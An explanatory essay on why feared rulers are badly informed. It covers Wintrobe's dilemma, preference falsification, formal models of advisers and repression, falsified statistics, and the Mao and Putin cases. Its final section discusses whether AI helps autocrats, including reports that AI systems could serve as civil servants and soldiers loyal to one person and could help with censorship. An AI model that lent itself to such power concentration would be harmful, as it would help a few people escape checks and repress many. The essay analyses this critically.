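# The dictator's information problem: why feared and flattered rulers are badly informed

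## The dictator's dilemma: subjects who hide their discontent

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think, and so the less secure he is. The usual illustration is the last public speech of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led communist Romania since 1965.

At midday on 21 December 1989 Ceaușescu addressed a rally in central Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara. According to The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2009), the regime had brought in almost 100,000 workers, hand-picked from the capital's big factories. The commentary on Making the History of 1989's *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989* adds that organisers told such crowds where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing. A few minutes in, a disturbance in the crowd made him stop mid-sentence.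 Live television showed him looking confused and arguing with hecklers he could not see, until a guard hurried him off the balcony. He fled by helicopter the next day, and on 25 December soldiers shot him and his wife Elena.

He had some reason to expect applause. Tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in August 1968, when he denounced the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia. Crowds had kept cheering since then because they were told to, and from a balcony he could not hear the difference between that and sincere support.

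A ruler can end up ignorant because his subjects hide their discontent, as the workers in the square had learned to do, or because his officials hide bad news from him. Officials are more likely to do this if he has picked them for loyalty over competence. Wintrobe's dilemma starts with the subjects.

### Fear, silence and flattery

A dictator can command worship, but he cannot use threats or money to find out whether it is genuine. Wintrobe argues that people who fear punishment avoid saying or doing anything that might displease the ruler, and that they become more careful as the threat gets worse. So as the ruler's power to hurt them grows, he learns less about what they think, and he has more reason to be afraid because he cannot tell friends from enemies. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it and his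 Greek dinner guests begged him to sing, so he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

Xenophon described this problem long before it had a name. In the *Hiero*, a dialogue in the collection *Scripta minora*, the poet Simonides tells the tyrant Hiero that he is lucky to hear constant praise and never any abuse. Hiero answers that silence is no comfort when he knows that everyone thinks ill of him, and that the praise sounds like flattery. Unlike Nero, who believed the applause, Hiero has stopped believing it, but he is no better informed, because he would hear the same praise whether people loved him or not.

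Subjects who hide their discontent are doing what Timur Kuran, another economist, named preference falsification. They publicly state a view they don't privately hold because honesty is risky. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everybody. People who come to dislike their government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and their silence helps make it look weak. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then bring down a government that had looked secure.

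Suppose a hundred workers in a square all hate the ruler. One will shout whatever happens, another will shout once he hears one voice, another once he hears two, and so on up to the last, who needs ninety-nine. The first worker's shout sets off all the others. But if the second worker is slightly more timid and also waits for two voices, the first shouts alone and the rally carries on. Nobody on the balcony or in the crowd could have told these two situations apart beforehand. A scholar in Making the History of 1989's *Scholar Interviews* gives a similar account of the booing in Bucharest, comparing it to a dam breaking, in which people felt able to boo once they heard thousands of others doing it.

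Kuran's account matters for Wintrobe's because it describes subjects misleading each other as well as the ruler, so the people who might overthrow him are also badly informed.

Wintrobe thought that dictators try to make up for their ignorance. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) argued that repression alone will not keep a regime going, and that successful dictators win the loyal support of some groups while repressing others. Caplan (1999), reviewing Wintrobe's earlier book, describes the method as what economists call an efficiency wage. The ruler pays supporters more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose. This works better for a dictator than for a firm, because people thrown out by the state have few other places to go.

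Caplan also objected that a public benefit such as a dam gives nobody a selfish reason to be loyal, since grumblers enjoy it as much as supporters do. If so, money works best on people whom the ruler can pay and dismiss one at a time, such as officers and officials, and less well on a whole nation. Paying for loyalty also doesn't make applause more informative, because people who receive a premium have an extra reason to clap. It may reduce the number of a ruler's enemies, but it doesn't help him identify those who remain.

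### A model of the ruler's gamble

The last step of Wintrobe's argument is doubtful, because a ruler with a large secret police may know very little and still be able to stop anyone who moves against him. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) use a formal model to weigh these two effects in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in February 2025. In the model, repression makes public support harder to believe, which they call the Wintrobe effect. Repression also makes it cheaper to mobilise (to deploy police or troops against a challenge that may or may not be coming), because the security forces are already on the payroll.

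In the model, a ruler faces an opposition, and neither side knows whether he is popular, which he is with probability *p*. Both then watch how the public behaves. The public always shows support for a popular ruler, but it also shows support for an unpopular one with probability *q*, which measures preference falsification and rises with repression. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise, and the opposition sees his decision before deciding whether to challenge him. He loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and is challenged.

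Power is worth 1 to whoever ends up with it, and a challenge costs the opposition *k*. If the ruler mobilises, he always stays in power, and his net payoff after the cost of mobilising is π. The cost of mobilising falls as repression rises, so π rises.

If the public shows discontent, the ruler has no dilemma. Everyone knows that he is unpopular, and he mobilises. The difficulty comes when the crowd cheers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a ruler with a cheering crowd is really popular is

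*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The opposition stays at home if that chance is at least 1 − *k*, because its expected gain from a challenge would be no more than *k*. If the chance is lower, the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised, so he must decide whether to mobilise. Mobilising is worth π to him. Holding back is worth the chance that the cheering is sincere, because he then survives only if it is.

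Suppose a ruler is probably unpopular (*p* = 0.3) and the burden of a challenge for the opposition is half the value of power (*k* = 0.5), so the bar is also 0.5.

| | Mild repression | Moderate repression | Severe repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular ruler still gets public support (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Payoff from mobilising (π) | below 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Chance he is popular, after public support | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
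| Opposition, if he does not mobilise | stays home | challenges | challenges |
| Ruler's choice after public support | holds back | holds back and gambles | mobilises |
| Overall chance that he keeps power | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Under mild repression the ruler may well be unpopular without knowing it, but he is safe because the opposition does not know either and the odds are too poor for it to try to overthrow him. He is no longer safe once *q* passes about 0.43. At the moderate level he still prefers to trust the crowd, because 0.42 is greater than 0.35, while the opposition bets that the crowd is lying. He falls whenever he is unpopular and the public has cheered him anyway, which happens 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Under severe repression he hardly believes the cheering, but he does not need to, because troops cost so little that he calls them out every time, including the three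 times in ten when he would have survived without them.

Wintrobe's premise, that repression deprives the ruler of information, therefore holds across the whole range, since the chance in the third row falls from left to right. His conclusion, that repression makes the ruler less secure, holds only from mild to moderate repression. Beyond that point the ruler regains security, but only through constant mobilisation.

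The result depends as much on the opposition's ignorance as on the ruler's. If the cost of a challenge rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.4. The moderate ruler's 0.42 is now above it, so he is perfectly safe, though he has learned nothing new about his subjects.

Hiero, who believes no praise, belongs in the right-hand column. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceaușescu in the middle column, as a ruler who trusted the cheering and lost power. That placement is odd for one of the harshest regimes in the Eastern bloc, but the model can't confirm or rule it out, because Gehlbach and colleagues don't measure where any real regime falls on the scale. The model also uses a single variable for repression, whereas a real government could strengthen its riot police without making people more afraid to talk.

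A partly rigged election can rescue the ruler in the middle column. He has to commit to a contest that he could lose, for instance by letting real opponents onto the ballot or inviting observers. He does best with an election that he always wins when he is popular and sometimes steals when he is not. On the numbers above, he can steal 71 per cent of the elections held when he is unpopular. A victory then leaves the opposition with even odds that he is popular, just enough to keep it at home. His payoff after public support rises from 0.42 to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.71, or 0.83, and his overall chance of keeping power rises from 58 to 88 per cent.

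In the model, the ruler decides whether to mobilise at the same time as he designs such an election, so he learns of a defeat too late to act on it and cannot use the vote as an opinion poll. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both had to step down after votes that went against them. The election protects the ruler because of what the opposition concludes from it. Under severe repression it is not worth the risk, because it would give him a payoff of 0.65, against 0.8 from mobilising. This fits the rarity of competitive elections in the most repressive states. Ceaușescu's Romania, for example, let only the candidates of a national front stand.

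Elections also do not necessarily make a regime less repressive. Without elections, a ruler who can build only a limited repressive apparatus does best to keep repression just below the level at which the opposition stops believing the crowds. Holding elections lets him repress more. Elections can lead him to choose less repression only where a repressive apparatus is easy to build.

### How much do Russians hide?

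All of this depends on the size of *q*, and researchers have tried to measure something close to it in one autocracy, Russia. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) used a list experiment, a survey method that lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answer. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, surveyed national samples of about 1,600 people in January and March 2015. One randomly chosen group saw the names of three politicians and said how many they supported, without saying which. The other group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin's. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of people who support Putin.

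In January the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies 81 per cent support. Asked directly, 86 per cent said that they supported him. Across both months and two different lists, the list estimates ranged from 79 to 81 per cent, with margins of error of around ten points, while direct answers ranged from 86 to 88 per cent. Few respondents seemed to be hiding discontent out of fear.

The method does not fully protect respondents, because anyone who answers "none" reveals that he does not support Putin. If everyone who claimed to support exactly one politician in fact supported none but was afraid to say so, the estimate of Putin's support would fall to about 45 per cent. The researchers thought that scenario implausible.

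Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, repeated the exercise between November 2020 and June 2022 and found a much bigger gap. They also ran the same test on people about whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie, and the results gave reason for caution about the method.

| | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
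| Fidel Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Fidel Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Fidel Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

The drop in Putin's support in the 2021 figures is more likely due to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount as a list gets longer, than to fear. Taken alone, the drop suggests that about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him, but Castro's support falls by just as many points. If fear were the cause, Russians would have to be afraid to disown Castro, a dead foreign leader, yet quite open about Navalny, the opposition leader whom the state had just arrested. Frye and colleagues lean towards the view that Putin was about as popular as the polls indicated, but say that they cannot be sure. About half of the people approached took part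 in these surveys, and the lists cannot measure the opinions of those who declined.

Answers to the direct question may be more informative than the list estimates. Declared support for Putin fell from 88 per cent in March 2015 to 63 per cent in November 2020, when more than a third of respondents did not tell a face-to-face interviewer that they supported him. The Kremlin could learn something from polls like these. The jump to 84 per cent after the invasion of Ukraine is harder to interpret because the state was criminalising dissent at the time. But some of the increase was probably real, since the list estimates also rose, from under 50 to 63 per cent on the comparable list.

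### Regimes that knew and fell anyway

In the model, the ruler has no source of his own and sees only what the opposition sees. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks the classic dilemma is wrong on this point. If repressive rulers were always uninformed, their regimes should be short-lived, yet single-party communist regimes outlast every other type of dictatorship. His book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) compares Bulgaria with China, mostly using files that officials wrote for other officials and never expected outsiders to read.

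In *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, an interview with Marquis, Dimitrov named the three institutions that gathered most of the information about popular discontent. The party had members throughout society who could report what people were saying, and it coordinated the other collectors. State security ran informants and surveillance. In internal journalism, which Dimitrov finds only in communist states, journalists investigated popular grievances and wrote classified reports on them for the leadership.

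People who suspect they are being watched hide their discontent, which is what spying is meant to uncover. Dimitrov therefore puts great weight on citizens' complaints. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that people who write in about housing or unpaid wages do not lie about what they want. This applies mainly to material grievances, since a complaint about politics could still bring punishment. Bulgarian, East German and Chinese officials also tracked rumours, and Bulgaria's state security once reported on people's dreams, though nobody in charge knew what to do with such material.

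These channels could warn the leadership while discontent was still private. Protests, competitive elections and a freer press also reveal discontent, but Dimitrov considers them poor tools for a dictator because they show unhappy people how many others are unhappy. In Gehlbach's model, by contrast, an election helps the ruler precisely because the opposition sees the result. The two views are compatible if the effect of publicity depends on the ruler's actual popularity, so that it helps a ruler who may well be popular but ruins one who is clearly unpopular.

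Interpreting complaints took some skill. Dimitrov expected to find that they rose as the East European regimes neared collapse, but they fell. Officials at the time understood that people stop writing to an office once they no longer expect it to help, and that some of them later protest in the street. In China, too, the rate of petitioning has been falling while protests have increased.

The system also collected too little information about ethnic minorities. Bulgaria and China couldn't recruit enough informants among them and received few complaints from them, and both governments fell back on repression and forced assimilation. The case is weaker still for other autocracies. Most have a secret police but no mass party of the communist kind, and military regimes may have no party at all. The files on recent China are closed. Dimitrov told Marquis that the government knew how unpopular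 its zero-COVID policy was before the protests of late 2022. He may be right, but he also told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that there is no archival evidence on those protests yet.

Dimitrov argues that the East European regimes saw the end coming in 1989 but could not act on what they knew. Ceaușescu's shocked expression on the balcony suggests that this was not true of the whole region, but the evidence for Bulgaria is good. Its leader, Todor Zhivkov, had detailed reports on how unpopular the government was, but without economic growth he did not have the money to buy people off. Fear had also sunk so low that punishing a few people would no longer deter the rest, and the regime did not have the forces to punish everyone.

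According to Matovski's (2024) review of Martin K. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information*, Zhivkov even knew that members of his own Politburo were plotting against him, but this did not save him. The plotters found the nerve to act only after reading the security services' reports on popular discontent.

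## Advisers and officials who hide bad news

The men who removed Zhivkov knew how weak he was because they had read the same reports he had. Any ruler who relies on well-informed subordinates risks being removed in this way, and some rulers avoid the risk by choosing loyal people who will never know enough to be dangerous. These advisers don't warn the ruler of trouble because they don't see it coming. Other advisers see it but flatter him. Lower-ranking officials, who may never meet him, falsify or withhold reports to protect their careers. These problems need different remedies, because a flatterer might tell the truth if the ruler stopped punishing people for it, but an incompetent adviser still wouldn't know it.

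### Why a ruler might want a worse adviser

In *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), the economists Egorov and Sonin built a formal model of the loyalty-competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between able subordinates who could profit from betraying him and loyal ones who advise him badly. An able vizier, or chief minister, is useful because he can tell which plotters are dangerous, but the same skill lets him judge when he would gain by changing sides. The prospect of punishment only partly deters him, because a ruler must survive a betrayal to punish it. Weak rulers therefore have the most reason to hire mediocre people. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is no use for precise forecasts.

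*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) bases a theory of how autocracies decay on a more general version of the same choice. In each period the ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*, but he can't see whether he is. He can choose a safe policy, which lowers his payoff but always keeps him in power, or a risky one, which doesn't lower his payoff but brings him down if he is vulnerable and someone challenges him. An adviser receives a signal about the danger that is right with probability *θ*, which ranges from 1/2 to 1. The ruler decides how able an adviser to appoint, but he does not know *R*, the reward the adviser would get from the opposition if the ruler fell.

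An adviser who sees no danger has no reason to lie. One who does see danger can report it and collect his wage, *w*, or he can tell the ruler that all is well. If he lies and the danger is real, the ruler falls and the adviser collects *R*. If he lies and the signal was wrong, the ruler survives, finds out and imposes a punishment, *π*. Lying pays if

*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / *qθ*] × (*w* + *π*).

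The expression in square brackets gives the odds that the alarm is false. It shrinks as *θ* rises, so a more able adviser will betray the ruler for less. Suppose a ruler is vulnerable 20 per cent of the time and the punishment is as large as the wage.

| | Able adviser (right 90% of the time) | Mediocre adviser (right 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees danger, rightly or wrongly | 26% of periods | 44% of periods |
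| Chance that the danger he sees is real | 69% | 27% |
| Reward above which he betrays the ruler | 1.9 times his wage | 6.3 times his wage |
| Misses a real danger | 2% of periods | 8% of periods |

The mediocre adviser is loyal because he can't rely on his own judgement. Nearly three-quarters of his alarms are false, so if he hid one, the ruler would probably still be in power afterwards. With an able adviser who was always honest, the ruler would fall in 2 per cent of contested periods, compared with 8 per cent with the mediocre one. But if the able adviser lies more than a third of the time when he correctly sees danger, the ruler would be safer with a mediocre adviser who never lies.

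The drawback of a mediocre adviser is that the ruler keeps paying for precautions he doesn't need. He will accept that if he has a lot to lose, but less readily if the precautions are expensive.

In the model, the winner of each struggle for power decides whether to kill the loser. Killing him makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it gives the winner a reputation for killing. A ruler who has killed before has no good name left to protect, so he always kills again. Anyone who overthrows him will therefore kill him too, to stop him from returning to power, unless he is likely to die soon anyway. Once a ruler has killed a rival, he expects to be killed if he loses power, so he starts to value loyalty more and ability less.

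A ruler who spares his rivals can hope that they will spare him. Egorov and Sonin point out that sparing rivals was once fairly common. Of the 54 leaders of Mexico in the nineteenth century, 17 held the office more than once, and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. But if a ruler expects his successor to kill him whatever he does, he gains nothing by mercy, so a cycle of killing can always sustain itself. A merciful regime can last only under some conditions, and more easily where repression doesn't work very well. Appointing a council helps somewhat, because no member can be sure that the others will join him in a lie. The ruler can then appoint abler people, though he still wants less able ones as the stakes rise.

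Egorov and Sonin's formulas don't support their conclusion that repression eventually makes a fatal mistake more likely. In the model, a fatal mistake means choosing the risky policy while vulnerable. A ruler with more to lose picks a weaker adviser because this makes him less likely to fall at each challenge, and the extra mistakes that result are needless precautions. Disastrous wars have to come from a different kind of decision, one in which nobody is tempted to betray the ruler but he still relies on the mediocre people he appointed for other reasons. Egorov and Sonin also make this argument, outside the formal model. The last row of the table shows this case, in which both advisers are honest and the weaker one misses the danger four times as often.

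Not every dictator wants an incompetent adviser. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model in which the adviser may seize power himself. The ruler in this model usually picks someone neither too able nor too inept, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A bungling ruler like Idi Amin of Uganda does without a regular deputy, because he can't count on winning a power struggle against one, and buying off a coup would cost him more than the help is worth. A very capable ruler like Kemal Atatürk can risk having a very capable deputy.

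### Flattery and omission

Even an able and loyal adviser may flatter the ruler, and once he has started, it is hard for him to stop. Suppose the harvest is 90, the plan was 100, and he reports 95. If next year's harvest is also 90 and he reports it honestly, the ruler sees a drop of five that never happened and wants to know who caused it. The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze models this problem in a 2024 paper, also called *The Dictator's Dilemma*. In his model, the ruler corrects his course in proportion to the shortfall he can see, while his advisers hide a growing part of the true shortfall. He governs well for between a few months and a year. The country then declines over many years, while he thinks things are going reasonably well.

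This result depends mostly on the assumption that lies can never shrink. Putkaradze finds that the system is more stable if advisers can take back a small lie unnoticed amid ordinary fluctuations. He also matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but the match can't show that flattery caused the damage, because Stalin was forcing peasants onto collective farms in the same years.

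Lower-level officials have their own reasons to keep quiet. The Soviet Union executed the civil servants who ran its 1937 census because it disliked their results, as the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes. Few officials today run that kind of risk, but most depend on their superiors for promotion. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) uses a leaked email archive to show what such officials leave out. The emails came from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province. Between 2012 and 2014, its staff wrote 643 reports covering 3,423 online complaints that had made people angry. They sent some of the reports to the province and kept the rest within the prefecture.

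The staff were more likely to pass upward complaints about schools or pollution than complaints accusing the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence. They also tended to hold back accusations against county governments whose officials shared a birthplace or a former workplace with the prefecture's leaders, and to pass on accusations against counties without such ties. According to Stanford News (2018), Pan and Chen considered whether the staff had thought some complaints unreliable or unimportant. That would not easily explain the favouritism, since accusations against officials with ties to the leaders are no less reliable than accusations against other officials.

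The staff misled the province by leaving things out and seldom made anything up. Omission is harder to punish because what they did send was true. This is a problem for Dimitrov's view that complaints give a regime honest information, since even complaints from citizens who may well be honest pass through dishonest officials.

The province could still have seen most of the complaints, because the prefecture could delete them only from websites it ran, and most stayed online where anyone could read them. By December 2016 Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had not caught any of the prefecture's leaders. The province may never have found out about them, or it may have known and not minded.

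### Who believes the growth figures?

The best-known evidence of false reporting in autocracies concerns economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP figures with satellite records of night-time light, which tends to increase with economic activity and is hard to fake. In data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. The difference suggests that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52 per cent over the 21 years would appear to have grown by 75 per cent.

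The estimate assumes that, after accounting for other differences between countries, growth would produce light at the same rate under both kinds of government if nobody lied. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) gives some reason to doubt this. It found that the link between light and GDP in China, Indonesia and the United States varied with the period, the satellite, the size of the area and whether it was urban. The satellites pass over in the small hours, so they mostly detect newly lit places and miss changes such as a restaurant staying open later. In American counties, a 1 per cent increase in lit area went with 0.27 per cent more GDP, but a 1 per cent increase in the brightness of lit areas went with only 0.03 per cent more.

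Gibson and colleagues do not test Martinez's comparison between countries, and nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. Honest error is another possible explanation. *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe, 2021) lists weak statistical offices, outdated methods and large informal economies among the reasons poorer countries get their figures wrong.

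Martinez controlled for statistical capacity, urbanisation and economic structure. The timing of the errors also looks deliberate. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), found that the gap widened in years of low growth, before elections and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. Weak statistical offices would not explain this pattern. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check, but not for trade, which they can.

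Although these patterns are good evidence that governments lie, they are poor evidence that anyone deceives the rulers themselves. A government that inflates growth before an election is trying to impress voters, and one that does so only after losing its aid may previously have wanted to look poor to keep the aid. In either case, the ruler could know that the published figures are false and have more accurate ones.

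According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the US ambassador in 2007, when he was running Liaoning province, that its GDP figures were "man-made". He said he watched electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending instead. If the cable is accurate, Li knew that his subordinates were dishonest and had not been able to change that, but he had found numbers that were harder for them to fake.

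National statisticians may discount local figures as well. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) used China's national GDP and night-time light to predict what local governments should have reported between 2011 and 2019. The figures they did report were about 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The national total therefore implied less growth than local officials claimed, though it may itself have been too high.

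### Two disasters

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly. It led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Local leaders competed to announce enormous harvests, and the state took grain from the countryside as if the harvests were real. Pan and Chen cite research by James Kung and Shuo Chen, who found that the provincial leaders with the strongest hopes of promotion were the most likely to falsify procurement figures, and that more people died as a result.

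However, the state could have taken too much grain even without these lies. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), found that death rates during the famine were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern. They attribute this to the procurement system, in which the government took a larger share from regions it expected to be productive and could not adjust the amounts when the harvest fell short. Under such a system, an honest report of a bad harvest may arrive too late to make any difference.

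In July 1959 Mao also received a warning from Peng Dehuai, his defence minister, who criticised the campaign in a private letter. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a purge of people with similar doubts. The famine was at its worst in 1960. Peng's fall must have taught other officials to keep quiet, so Mao was probably less well informed afterwards, but he had caused this himself by rejecting information he already had.

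The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is harder to judge because the archives are closed, but some of the background is on record. Egorov and Sonin describe how Putin came to rely on old personal connections over professional officials, and gave high posts to junior security officers and as many as seven former bodyguards. Three days before the invasion, at a televised meeting of his security council, he humiliated Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, who was stumbling over his lines. The meeting was staged, but it shows how Putin treated an official who hesitated.

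Most claims about what Putin's advisers told him in private are inferences. Egorov and Sonin themselves call the evidence of botched intelligence anecdotal. In March 2022 the White House said that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going, but it published no proof, and the claim concerned the period after he had decided to invade. Putin could have misjudged the war without anyone misleading him, since American officials, who had no reason to flatter him, also expected Kyiv to fall within days.

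Putin could easily have found better advice. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, warned in a Moscow newspaper that Ukrainians would not welcome Russian troops and that Russia would not win quickly. Egorov and Sonin also say that Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts, in public and in private, unless they fully supported the war. This fits poorly with their model, in which a ruler always follows his adviser's advice and goes wrong because the adviser is incompetent or treacherous. If Putin heard good advice and rejected it, a more competent adviser would not have helped.

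Cases like these also prove little about autocracies in general, because people choose ones that ended badly. Egorov and Sonin's other examples include Nicholas II entering the First World War, Saddam Hussein invading Kuwait and Argentina's junta seizing the Falkland Islands. They concede that each leader had arguments for his decision, and that Argentina's General Galtieri had some reason to expect a muted British response. Their list includes no gambles that succeeded. Putin consulted only a handful of security officials before deciding to take Crimea in 2014, and that decision worked on his own terms.

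Elected leaders misjudge wars too. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States badly underestimated the cost of civil war and reconstruction when it invaded Iraq in 2003, even though its press and opposition were free to object. They add that the mistake did not threaten the American government's stability as Galtieri's and Saddam's wars threatened theirs. Failure is therefore more dangerous for a dictator, but that doesn't show he was worse informed when he started the war.

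A fairer test compares many regimes without selecting the failures. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares their economic growth, using eight sets of GDP figures and eight ways of classifying autocracies. Whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the difference came mainly from personalist regimes, in which power belongs to one man more than to a party or an army. Dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. This would be expected if rulers with nobody to restrain them surround themselves with loyal but mediocre people. But the paper traces the poor growth to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict, and even a well-informed ruler might accept all of these to stay in power.

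## Whether AI lets autocrats see more clearly

A ruler depends on what other people choose to tell him, so silent subjects and evasive officials leave him badly informed. AI might reduce that dependence because it can infer what people think from what they do and take over some of the work of the officials he relies on for information.

### The case that AI helps

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could give dictatorships an advantage over democracies. He treats the two as rival ways of processing information. In the twentieth century, nobody could process enough information in one place to run a country well, so democracies did better by spreading decisions among many people. Machine learning may reverse this, because it improves with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts the records of a billion people in one database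 will get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million.

Harari also imagines a future North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that measures blood pressure and brain activity, so the state can detect when someone feels angry at a picture of Kim Jong Un. The bracelet would bypass preference falsification only if it could distinguish anger from fear.

In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier looked at officials instead. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that AI seems to offer autocrats two ways out of the loyalty-competence trade-off. They can watch their subordinates more closely or replace them.

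China has tried to watch its officials more closely with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. An official can leave a complaint out of a report, as propaganda staff did in the prefecture Pan and Chen studied, but it is much harder to make the records of many other offices agree with his story. In 2019, local governments began rolling the system back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

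Gunitsky thinks Zero Trust probably worked too well. The figure of 8,700 isn't enough to confirm this, because it doesn't show how many of the accusations were right or how many corrupt officials the system missed. But the rollback suggests that information about officials has limited use for a ruler who still needs those officials to act on it.

Closer surveillance could also make officials less candid. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects autocrats to use AI to root out bureaucrats who drag their feet, leak or refuse to cooperate. Officials who know that AI reads their messages have good reason to stop putting doubts in writing, so the ruler might receive fewer warnings even while catching more thieves.

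Replacing officials with AI would avoid this problem. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems better than top human experts could do the work of soldiers and civil servants while staying loyal to one person.

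Such loyalty would remove the danger that an able vizier poses to the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model. An AI that no offer from the opposition could sway would never change sides, however able it was, so the ruler could appoint the best adviser available.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms as well as orders. That pressure is likely to be weaker in a dictatorship.

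Something like this substitution may have begun in China's army. By January 2026, purges had removed five of the six men Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the purges and the army's turn to AI both stem from Xi's lack of full trust in his commanders. The army's official newspaper keeps insisting that humans will have the final say. Lim counted 45 articles that made this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The count is evidence of the army's public position, but Xi's motives are still open to interpretation.

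### Learning from people who censor themselves

Harari assumes that a government with more data has more information. Farrell (2023) replies in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that officials will manipulate any data that affects their careers, and that a machine trained on bad data gives bad answers. Autocracies also have fewer critics who can point out the errors.

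A related problem arises when subjects censor themselves. A censorship model learns to recognise forbidden opinions from examples, but under heavy repression people avoid writing such opinions down, so the model has few examples to learn from and gets worse at spotting them. The political scientist Eddie Yang, who has tested this, calls it the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

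Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. The model's accuracy fell as repression and earlier censorship increased. It fell further in crises, when people reveal what they really want, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Censors most need the model in a crisis, but that is also when posts differ most from those it was trained on.

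More data from Weibo, the censored platform, hardly improved accuracy. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the Chinese state did not censor, improved it significantly because they contained the kinds of criticism that Weibo users had learned to avoid. Yang and Roberts (2023) therefore warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can make repressive AI more effective.

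Borrowed data has limits too. Law (2026) notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that Chinese people on domestic platforms use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Twitter, and that in simulations, foreign data did not fully make up for the bias. Human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't collect more examples of the code.

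Yang's experiment predates current language models, so its result probably applies less strongly to them. A model trained on a large share of the world's writing, including uncensored Chinese, does not need thousands of domestic examples to recognise an insult to the Communist Party. It may also be able to interpret a new pun from context. Yang's result with Twitter also suggests that outside knowledge can fill part of the gap.

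But Yang measured how well AI finds dissent that people express, and Wintrobe's ruler wants to know about dissent that they keep to themselves. Since people don't post about that dissent, AI could detect it only by finding some other difference between contented and discontented people, in what they buy, where they go or whom they talk to.

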